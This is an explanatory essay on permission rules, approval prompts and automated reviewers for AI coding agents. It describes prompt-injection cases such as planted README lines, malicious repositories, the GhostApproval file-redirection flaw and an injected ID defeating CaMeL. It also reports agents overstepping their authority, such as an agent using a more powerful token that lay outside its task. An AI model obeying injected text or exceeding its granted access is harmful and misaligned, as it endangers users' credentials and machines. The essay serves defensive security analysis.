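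It is easy to overlook how long a permission lasts. When a Claude Code user approves file edits for more than one action, the approval ends with the session. But if the user answers a shell prompt with "don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to every future session in that repository. The user may have been thinking only of the current task, but the rule will still apply when the agent later reads a stranger's bug report, which could contain malicious instructions.

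### Which rule wins

Rules come in three kinds: deny, ask and allow. They often overlap, as when a developer allows all `git` commands but wants to be asked before `git push`, which publishes code. Products resolve these overlaps differently.

| Product | How it resolves overlapping rules | What happens to `git push` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Checks deny rules, then ask, then allow, and stops at the first match | Asks |
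| Codex, as of May 2026 | Applies the strictest rule that matches | Asks |
| Docker's agent | Checks deny rules, then allow, then ask | Runs without asking |

The first two orders come from Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Rules*. In the third, an ask rule can't override an allow rule that matches the same command, so Docker tells users to narrow or remove the allow rule. A developer who copied a policy from Claude Code into Docker's agent could lose a confirmation step without noticing.

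In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides an allow rule even when the allow rule is more specific. For example, someone who denies every command of a cloud company's tool can't then allow just the command that lists files. An employer's deny rule also applies regardless of what the employee's own settings allow. However, on a personal machine without organisation-managed settings or a company login, a type of extension called a mod can approve an action that a deny rule blocks.

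A downloaded project can include permission rules too, and a malicious project could use them to grant its own requests. Claude Code therefore applies a project's allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies deny and ask rules immediately, since these can only restrict the agent. Codex loads a project's rules only once the user has trusted the project. In both cases, the user has to judge the project before working in it, when she knows least about it. The familiar name on Microsoft's altered repositories would have been a reason to accept.

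### The authorisation function

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, write the harness's decision as a function. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of actions the sandbox permits without approval, $P$ the set of saved allow rules, and $[\![\pi]\!]$ the set of all actions that a rule $\pi$ matches. The agent may then take any action in the following set without asking:

$$\mathcal{A}(P) = \mathcal{S} \cup \bigcup_{\pi \in P} [\![\pi]\!]$$

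For a proposed action $a$, the harness decides:

$$\mathrm{Auth}(a; P) = \begin{cases} \text{Pass} & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{A}(P) \\ \text{Ask} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This version leaves out deny and ask rules. With $D$ for the actions that deny rules match and $Q$ for those that ask rules match, Claude Code's order becomes:

$$\mathrm{Auth}(a) = \begin{cases} \text{Block} & \text{if } a \in D \\ \text{Ask} & \text{if } a \in Q \text{ and } a \notin D \\ \text{Pass} & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{A}(P) \text{ and } a \notin D \cup Q \\ \text{Ask} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

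Neither version takes the user's request or the text that prompted the action as input. If a rule allows the installer to run, it runs whether the package came from the README's genuine list or from a line someone planted. The decision is therefore predictable, and persuasion can't change it, but it also can't distinguish the developer's purposes from a stranger's.

The function also shows what a user agrees to by choosing "don't ask again". Saving a rule changes the permitted set to

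$$\mathcal{A}(P \cup \{\pi\}) = \mathcal{A}(P) \cup [\![\pi]\!]$$

The user has looked at one action but approved everything in $[\![\pi]\!]$. Such approvals can only enlarge the permitted set, until someone deletes a rule. Codex sometimes proposes a rule along with its request, and OpenAI tells users to review the proposal carefully before accepting it. This advice matters because text in a repository can lead an agent to request a broader rule than its task needs, as Yang and colleagues showed in October 2026.

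### A policy for the repository session

Suppose the project in the example session is written in Python. The developer wants the agent to get the tests running, and she doesn't know who wrote the README. A policy for that job could look like this:

| Scope | Goes ahead without asking | Asks first | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Files in the project folder | Other ordinary files | Server keys, cloud settings, browser data and password stores |
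| Writing | Most files in the project folder | Instruction files, and scripts that run automatically when someone builds or installs the project | Everything outside the folder |
| Running | The project's test command, inside the sandbox | The package installer and any other command that changes something | Publishing code |
| Network | The public package registry | Any other site | The company's internal network |
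| Credentials | None | None | All of the developer's own |
| Duration | Until the session ends | One action per approval | Permanently |

If the agent installs all dozen packages with one command, this policy interrupts the developer once. The agent reads the README freely, asks to install the packages, and downloads them from the registry. Python can keep packages inside the project's folder, so the installer doesn't need to write anywhere else. The agent then runs the tests, edits the configuration file, and runs the tests again, all without asking.

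If the agent tries to run an extra setup script because of a planted line, the developer gets a second question. If she approves the script out of habit, it still can't read her keys. The separate question about instruction files follows OWASP's advice that an agent shouldn't modify its own instructions without the developer's approval. OWASP also recommends extra scrutiny of files that run automatically, because a harmful change to one may take effect long after the session, on someone else's machine.

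The policy does little to protect against a malicious package on the genuine list. Strangers can publish packages to the registry, so limiting the agent to it restricts where the agent can send data more than what it can download. The developer would see a dozen unfamiliar names and probably approve the list. The package's code would then run in the sandbox, where it could change the project but not take her credentials.

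The policy also assumes that the tests need no special access. If half of them need the company's cloud database, the agent will fail or ask for more access. She then has to decide whether to give the agent a temporary key to a test database or run those tests herself.

### Why a rule for Python permits nearly everything

An agent may run dozens of different small Python programs while it looks for a bug. A rule that allows one exact command won't stop the permission prompts, so a tired developer may write a rule that allows every command beginning with `python`.

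Python is an interpreter, so it runs any program it is given, and that program can delete a folder, read a file, contact a server or start any other software on the computer. For this rule, $[\![\pi]\!]$ therefore includes nearly everything the developer's account can do, except what a sandbox prevents. Her deny rules for particular commands don't help much, because a Python program can delete files without using the shell's delete command.

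The test command also allows more than it appears to. Tests are programs, and the policy lets the agent edit them, so an agent that can run the tests can run any code it has put in the folder. The policy therefore requires tests to run inside the sandbox. A narrow command rule reduces accidents and leaves a clearer record, but it can't confine an agent that can write the programs it runs.

By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a shell allow rule, and many of them had a broad one. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers about as broad in practice.

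Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with hardly any limit. If they are shares of the rule writers, about a quarter of active users had such a rule:

$$0.495 \times (0.05 + 0.43) \approx 0.24$$

The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had at some time turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with checks off.

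Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing prompts with its automated reviewer, so it had a reason to show that users were abandoning the old system. The figures also don't show how many of these people were running the agent on an isolated machine, where Anthropic's documentation permits turning checks off. But even the lower reading, a quarter of users, is a lot. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because they would let commands skip the reviewer, and restores them when the user switches to another mode.

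### A rules file compared with a gate

Many teams write their limits in an instruction file instead, although the harness doesn't enforce what it says.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried to measure the difference. The independent researcher registered the hypotheses and analysis code in advance, then ran the agents in October 2026 with their permission prompts off. Three agents took part in the security tests: Claude Code, Codex, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Each met four temptations:

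- A service refused the agent's request, and the documentation described another route marked as off limits.
- The agent's login token didn't work, and a more powerful one lay in a file the task didn't require.
- Text in the project or in a service's reply told the agent to send its token somewhere.
- A file recommended an unfamiliar package for a job that Python could do without it.

Dhuri built five small repositories for each temptation. Every agent worked through them with no instruction file, with a one-page rules file that included a rule about the temptation, and with a neutral file of similar length. That gave 15 runs per temptation for each kind of file.

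For the first three temptations, Dhuri also built a gate, a filter between the agent and a mock service. It compared each request with a fixed list, without using a model, and blocked the forbidden ones, much as a deny rule does.

Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three with no file and two with the rules file. All five runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In the 45 runs without a gate, which used the neutral file, forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7, and the service refused them in 3 of those.

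These results can't show whether the rules file worked. Dhuri had planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script left the gate on in every run with no file or with the rules file. So nobody knows how often those agents would have crossed a boundary without it. The samples were also too small to support a verdict under the study's own rules. The gate's perfect score was close to guaranteed because Dhuri knew every forbidden request beforehand and could list it. Dhuri acknowledges that the result doesn't cover boundaries a team can't list in advance.

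The study offers weak evidence that written advice helps. Without a rules file, OpenCode used the more powerful token in all 5 runs. With the file, it tried to use the token only once, and the gate stopped it before the token reached the service. Five runs prove little, but the result is consistent with experiments by Qu and colleagues, in which agents overstepped less when the prompt stated what the user had authorised.

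The rules file also made Codex worse at ordinary programming tasks. It passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points. One line of the file required a special key on requests that a client might send twice, and another required the agent to implement exactly what the task specified. Codex applied the first line to parts of the program where the task hadn't mentioned a key, which broke them. Its reading was defensible, since the file also instructed agents to choose the strictest reading when in doubt. A deny rule would have had the same effect on all four agents, because no model has to interpret it.

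A developer can use the file to explain what she wants in cases she can't list, and the harness to block the few actions she never wants.

### Limiting authority before the agent reads untrusted text

The authorisation function returns the same result before and after the agent has read untrusted text. Several designs instead make the agent's permissions depend on what it reads, or fix its plan before it reads anything.

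The simplest way to set permission scopes is with a checklist. In June 2025 Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending them private data, so Willison advises avoiding the combination. The Comet browser had all three when an attacker hijacked it through a meeting invitation, and removing any one would have prevented the theft of the user's files.

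Meta, the owner of Facebook, extended the idea in October 2025 with its Rule of Two. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these powers unless a person supervises it:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates with the outside.

The last item is wider than Willison's, because it covers an agent that deletes files as well as one that leaks them.

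An agent running under the developer's full account has all three powers in the repository session. It has to read the README and install packages, so the example policy removes its access to her private data.

Other jobs need all three powers. An agent that answers customers' emails has to read what strangers write, look up their orders and send replies. Under the Rule of Two, a person has to supervise it, which removes much of the reason for having the agent. Limiting an agent to two powers doesn't guarantee safety. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change files may wreck the project even if it can't see any secrets.

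#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates planning from reading untrusted text. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program. An instruction planted in the text can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads that text.

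CaMeL's design resembles the separate channel for data that databases have and language models lack. It moderately reduces task completion on office-style work. In its designers' tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Fixing the plan in advance would probably limit coding agents more, because much of their usefulness comes from changing the plan after reading something. For the repository session, the first model could plan to read the README, extract the package names and install them. It couldn't plan the repairs, because the right repair depends on error messages that haven't appeared yet.

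A fixed plan also leaves some details to be filled in later, and an attacker can supply them. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home, where an owner asked it to give a family member access using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps but used a different ID, which an attacker had added to the message, and so gave the attacker access to the house. An attacker could supply a package name in a README in the same way.

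CaMeL's designers foresaw this type of attack. CaMeL records where each value came from, and an operator can write a policy that prevents a message from determining who gets access. Ji and colleagues don't describe such a policy in their test, so it shows that a fixed plan isn't enough by itself, but not that the whole design fails.

#### Mandatory access control

Ji and colleagues' framework, SEAgent, applies mandatory access control, an older approach in which central rules decide what each part of a system may do. It lets the agent plan as it goes and tracks where information travels. Someone first labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its action is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. While the agent works, SEAgent records which tool's results reached the agent before each new call and compares that path with its policies.

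The main policy against injection blocks a call if both of these conditions hold:

- Earlier in the path, the agent received unfiltered information from an outside source.
- The new call would write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity.

Another policy stops an agent that has read highly sensitive personal data from then sending email. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call.

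Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart from one another:

| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with two tools | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
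| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
| False alarm rate, across the three task groups | Not applicable | 5.26–18.31% | 0–5.13% |

SEAgent also stopped every attack in a second benchmark, InjecAgent. The loss of usefulness in the table looks small, but the figures for usefulness and false alarms come from API-Bank, a set of tasks without attackers, while the attack figures come from AgentDojo. A policy that blocked every sensitive action would also bring the attack success rate to 0%, so the results would be stronger if Ji and colleagues had reported how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the agent finished under SEAgent.

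SEAgent reduced performance more in another test, in which it managed the agent's memory of earlier conversation. Correct calls fell from 74.39% to 50.00% on tasks with two tools, although the average over all tasks fell only from 72.97% to 68.29%. Ji and colleagues also measured speed and success with several agents working together, but they left policy enforcement out of that test, so the results don't measure how the policies affect a team of agents.

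Both false alarms involved Wikipedia. The agent looked something up there and then tried to record health data or book an appointment, and SEAgent blocked it because the Wikipedia tool carried the "unfiltered" label. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the tool as trusted in real use. That would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, and some early injections were commands added to a Wikipedia article.

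Fixed labels cause a similar problem in the repository session. The agent uses one tool to read both the developer's notes and the stranger's README. If that tool is labeled "local", the injection policy never applies to the README. If it is labeled "external, unfiltered", SEAgent blocks the installation as soon as the agent has read anything, so the agent can't finish the job. The framework suits an assistant whose tools each have one clear purpose much better than an agent with a shell.

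SEAgent can also ask the user instead of blocking. If the user chooses to always allow the same pattern, SEAgent saves a permanent exception. The exception covers one exact path of information, so it is much narrower than a rule for all Python commands, but like that rule, it stays in effect after the task ends.

### What official bodies advise

Six government cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint advice on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) asks organisations to consider first whether they need an agent. For repetitive work, it may be less risky to use another form of automation or to drop a low-value process. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the guidance also strongly recommends restricting agents' access to sensitive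 data and critical systems.

Britain's NCSC, one of the six, has separately given similar advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC tells organisations never to give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. It says they should grant the minimum access an agent needs, for the shortest time possible, and limit which actions it can take. If an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what an agent does, the NCSC considers the agent "not ready for deployment".

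The American standards agency NIST is working on more detailed guidance. In August 2025, its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed sets of security controls for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In early 2026, the agency was collecting comments on an outline for a different use, predictive AI.

The published advice mostly restates least privilege and doesn't specify which commands a developer should allow. The NCSC's advice on time limits is the hardest to follow in current products, because a shell rule saved with "don't ask again" has no expiry date and the developer has to remember to delete it.

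## Asking the user to confirm an action

When no rule determines whether an agent may take an action, the harness asks the user. She knows what she meant by her request, which no saved rule contains. For example, a developer can notice that a package the agent is trying to install has nothing to do with her tests.

Users can apply what they know only if the confirmation step lets them. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), the agent must ask before the action takes effect and show the user the right evidence, the user needs an independent basis for judging the request, and a refusal must stop the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

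In the repository session, the request to install a dozen packages meets most of these conditions. It comes before the installation, it lists the packages, and the agent installs nothing if the user refuses. But she has only the packages' names and a stranger's README to go by, so she can judge little beyond whether the request fits the task.

### What approval rates can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It blames approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they start approving them without reading. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference between the two figures, which may reflect different users or a different way of counting.

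The same users say no more often when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of plans, so they are clearly willing to read and push back in some situations. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as disliking a design, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless either, because most requests are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a thousand is dangerous. A user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of requests. Claude Code's users refuse about 30 in every thousand, so at least 29 of those refusals would be of requests that weren't dangerous. We can't tell from the approval rate whether the dangerous request was among the 30.

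The same assumption helps explain why attention fades. Anthropic writes that prompts ask developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A developer who sees 100 a day would get through most days without meeting a dangerous one:

$$(1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 0.90$$

If a user sees 100 confirmation prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, she would see a dangerous request about every ten working days. At five seconds per prompt, she would spend 83 minutes reading prompts for each dangerous one. By then, she would have learned from hundreds of harmless prompts that approving is safe.

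### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic directly tested whether people catch dangerous requests by planting them in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never caused anything dangerous to run.

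The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining numbers:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking the testers as well as the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a gain of about half a percentage point. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the reviewer missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, although the testers blocked only six of them, which is too few to be sure.

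People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop may come from differences between testers. Those who click quickly would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the planted command at random.

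At the testers' average rate, the developer with 100 prompts a day would wait a long time between useful refusals:

$$\frac{1}{0.001 \times 0.136} \approx 7{,}350 \text{ prompts}$$

That is more than 73 working days, during which she would approve about six other dangerous commands.

The study has several limits. Anthropic commissioned it and published it to justify making the reviewer the default. The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because none of their own code was at stake, or more careful because they knew about the evaluation. Each tester met only one planted command, so the study couldn't measure whether people become more alert after catching one. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer blocked in this study, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

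These limits are unlikely to make the 13.6% figure reassuring. Willison, who is generally sceptical of using models as a defence, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He also notes that the reviewer still let 11% of the commands through.

### Where people do better

People caught far more in an independent experiment with shorter sessions and plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in everyday language, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

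More than a third of the requests in Yan's experiment deserved a refusal, so participants had reason to keep reading, and nobody had to interpret a shell command. The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% therefore doesn't mean that non-programmers are better judges. Even under these conditions, participants approved actions that seemed helpful. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let it read private messages.

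Yan compared this arrangement with two others that asked fewer questions:

| Who decided | Participants | Average number of prompts | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules the user had written, which could say "allow", "ask" or "never" | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

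Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The model passed all seven out-of-scope actions to the user, so participants in that group should have refused seven of their ten prompts, but they approved nearly half of those seven. Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was running. They then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they saw. They may have felt that choosing "ask" had already protected them, but Yan didn't test that explanation. The comparison is also imperfect because, late in recruitment, Yan assigned new participants only to the group that wrote rules.

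A session of 18 prompts is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't contradict the decline that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts. It does show that asking fewer questions isn't enough.

### What developers report about themselves

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.7% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee complained that careful approval defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

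Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to be much more careful than others about approving actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be chance. This matters because an agent can leak a password while writing good code, and reviewing the code won't reveal the leak.

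Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Training that only tells developers about such problems is therefore unlikely to fix approval fatigue.

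Some evidence of the same habit comes from outside surveys. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of changes written by people fell over a similar period in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their work. These reviewers also judged finished code, usually with hours to do it, whereas a permission prompt holds up work in progress.

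Some experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and interrupt it when needed. According to Resilient Cyber's summary of Anthropic's usage data, new users let Claude Code run with automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting can stop an agent from continuing with a mistake, but it may come too late to prevent harm that can't be undone, such as sending a password to a stranger.

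Supervising an agent is also difficult when it operates the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised such an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the task when something looked wrong. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

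### What phones and browsers taught

Android's designers faced this problem earlier, when the system showed people a list of permissions whenever they installed an app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during installation, both in a survey of 308 users and in a laboratory study of 25. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant, so most people would have struggled to make a good decision even if they had read the list.

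Some warnings do work, though. *Alice in Warningland*, published a year later by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, who had also led the Android study, used data from more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. The rate depended heavily on the warning. For problems with a site's encrypted connection, users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings but only 33% of Firefox's, as Dark Reading reported at the time. Google later redesigned Chrome's version to visually favour the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points.

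An agent's confirmation prompt lacks some advantages of a browser's malware warning. The browser warning appears rarely and describes the danger in words, and the user can usually go to another site. A coding agent may prompt the user dozens of times in an afternoon, each time showing a command, and refusing holds up work the user requested. Designers can more easily reduce the number of prompts and explain the danger than prevent a refusal from delaying the work.

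### When the prompt leaves out the effect

Even a careful user can approve something dangerous if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

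On 8 July 2026, the security company Wiz disclosed a more serious version of this problem in six coding agents. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes how a malicious repository could lead an agent to change a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's computer while the confirmation prompt named a harmless-looking file in the project. The attack relied on the agent trusting the repository's setup instructions and the developer believing the file name in the prompt. The agent made the change with the developer's own file permissions, and the change could give the attacker lasting remote access to her computer.

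In Claude Code, the model's reasoning had correctly identified the real file, but the prompt didn't mention it. Three of the other products made the change before the user could approve or refuse anything:

| Product | What the user saw | Response, as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the change | Amazon released a fix on 27 May |
| Google Antigravity | A request that named the wrong file | Google released a fix on 22 May |
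| Cursor | A request that named the wrong file | Cursor released a fix on 5 June |
| Claude Code | A request that named the wrong file | Anthropic rejected the report, but current versions show a warning |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the change | Its maker acknowledged the report and announced no fix |
| Augment | No request | The company calls the behaviour expected and plans no patch |

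*GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain* reports Augment's position, citing the company's statement to SC Media. ITPro found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Wiz sells a product that detects the attack, but the three fixes show that other companies took the finding seriously.

Anthropic argued that the case was "outside our current threat model", the set of attacks the product is designed to resist, because the user had trusted the folder at the start of the session and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. Wiz has the better argument, because the edit prompt is supposed to protect a developer who was wrong to trust the folder, and it can't do that if it names the wrong file.

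Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning in version 2.1.32, on 5 February, nine days before it received the report. But Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected. Perhaps the warning didn't cover Wiz's case, but neither company explains the discrepancy.

GhostApproval is a different failure from approval fatigue and needs a different remedy, because a developer could read every word of one of these misleading requests and still approve it. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, every tester could have caught the dangerous command by reading the prompt.

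### Designing a better confirmation step

Researchers have tested only some of the design rules that this evidence suggests.

The main evidence for asking users less often is the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study. Yan's results are a reason not to expect too much from this approach. It also requires another way to decide the requests that the user no longer sees, and turning her past approvals into allow rules would be a poor choice. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a harness that treats it as a preference could make her least careful decisions permanent. Removing dangerous powers that the task doesn't need avoids this problem because no one has to decide whether to allow their use.

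More evidence supports asking users about plans, though none of it concerns attacks. Besides the 39% rejection rate, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people finished tasks 13.54% faster when they confirmed an agent's work at chosen points during the task instead of only at the end, and 81% preferred checking during the task. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), some developers said they already draft plans with their agents.

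However, a user who approves a plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. In the repository session, the developer could approve a sensible plan before the agent opened the README and encountered the planted line. The harness would need to ask again when the agent departs from the plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had stopped agents for changing more than they requested were more likely to want to be asked at that point.

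It makes sense to save individual prompts for steps that the user can't undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the amount of oversight to the possible harm and choosing reversible actions when possible, such as moving a file to the recycle bin instead of deleting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists flagging irreversible actions as an alternative to approving every step. This rule is based on reasoning and hasn't been tested. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, but nobody has measured whether they catch more of the dangerous ones. Reversibility is also little help in judging access to secrets, because reading a password changes nothing on the computer and the harm comes when the agent sends it somewhere.

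A prompt should therefore show the real target of an action and, if information will leave the computer, its destination. Wiz recommends that harnesses work out which file a change will reach before they display the request, warn the user if that file is outside the project, and change nothing until the user approves. GhostApproval shows why all three steps are necessary. No one has measured how much they improve people's decisions. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes in their agents' code were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action, but this may be because careful people both inspect changes and approve fewer sensitive actions.

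Refusing should be easy, and the agent should understand what the user is refusing. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. A developer who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may want it to delete a different one or to stop deleting things altogether. If the agent has to guess, it may return with a slightly different request, and each repetition gives her another chance to approve by mistake. The improvement in Chrome's warning suggests that making the safe choice more prominent would help, but a developer who refuses may have to give up the result she asked for rather than just one web page.

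Companies can check whether any of this works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes sending approvers harmless but clearly wrong requests, which the system blocks even if they are approved, and recording how often approvers refuse and how quickly they respond. Anthropic's study did this once with hired testers. Employers could regularly test the people who approve real actions, which would tell them more than an approval rate.

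For the planted setup script in the repository session, a good prompt would show the developer that the README suggested the script, that her request didn't mention it, and which sites the script will contact. She could then refuse this script or every script that downloads programs. But the harness can show only what it can find out before the script runs. For a script like the one in Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration, an accurate prompt could state at most that the script will run code nobody has seen yet.

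## Letting a second model approve actions

Anthropic and OpenAI both let users delegate permission requests to an automated reviewer, which, unlike a person, doesn't get tired of reading them. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the company's reviewer caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. But a reviewer, like the agent, has to infer what the user meant from what the user typed.

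Claude Code's version, auto mode, is the better documented of the two. Anthropic announced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview for the Team plan, well before it became the default.

### An action's path through auto mode

Only some of the agent's actions in the repository session reach the reviewer. As of November 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Code uses the first of these steps that applies:

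1. The user's own allow, ask and deny rules settle most of the actions they match.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead without review. The main exceptions are edits to protected files, such as the settings of the code editor or of Claude Code itself, which go to the reviewer.
3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to connected services and tasks that the agent hands to helper agents.

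Anthropic exempted project edits because review takes time and a developer can inspect the changes later through version control. The configuration edit therefore skips the reviewer, while the package installation and the test runs go to it unless an allow rule covers them.

The reviewer is told to block when in doubt, and first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the same material and reasons before giving a final verdict. Most actions pass the first check, so few require the extra computation of the second.

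Both checks use the same policy, which lists more than twenty kinds of action to block and a few exceptions. The reviewer applies the block rules, then the exceptions, and then considers what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. A question such as "Can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

One exception allows packages declared in the project's own dependency files, so the dozen packages would normally be allowed. If a planted line told the agent to download and run some other program, a block rule would apply. A malicious package among the declared dependencies would probably be allowed under the same exception.

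When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, reaching either limit ended an unattended run. By November, Claude Code blocked the action but let the run continue, which is more convenient but removes a way of stopping an agent that keeps trying. If the reviewer fails to return a decision, Claude Code blocks the action, whereas goose's optional reviewer allows it.

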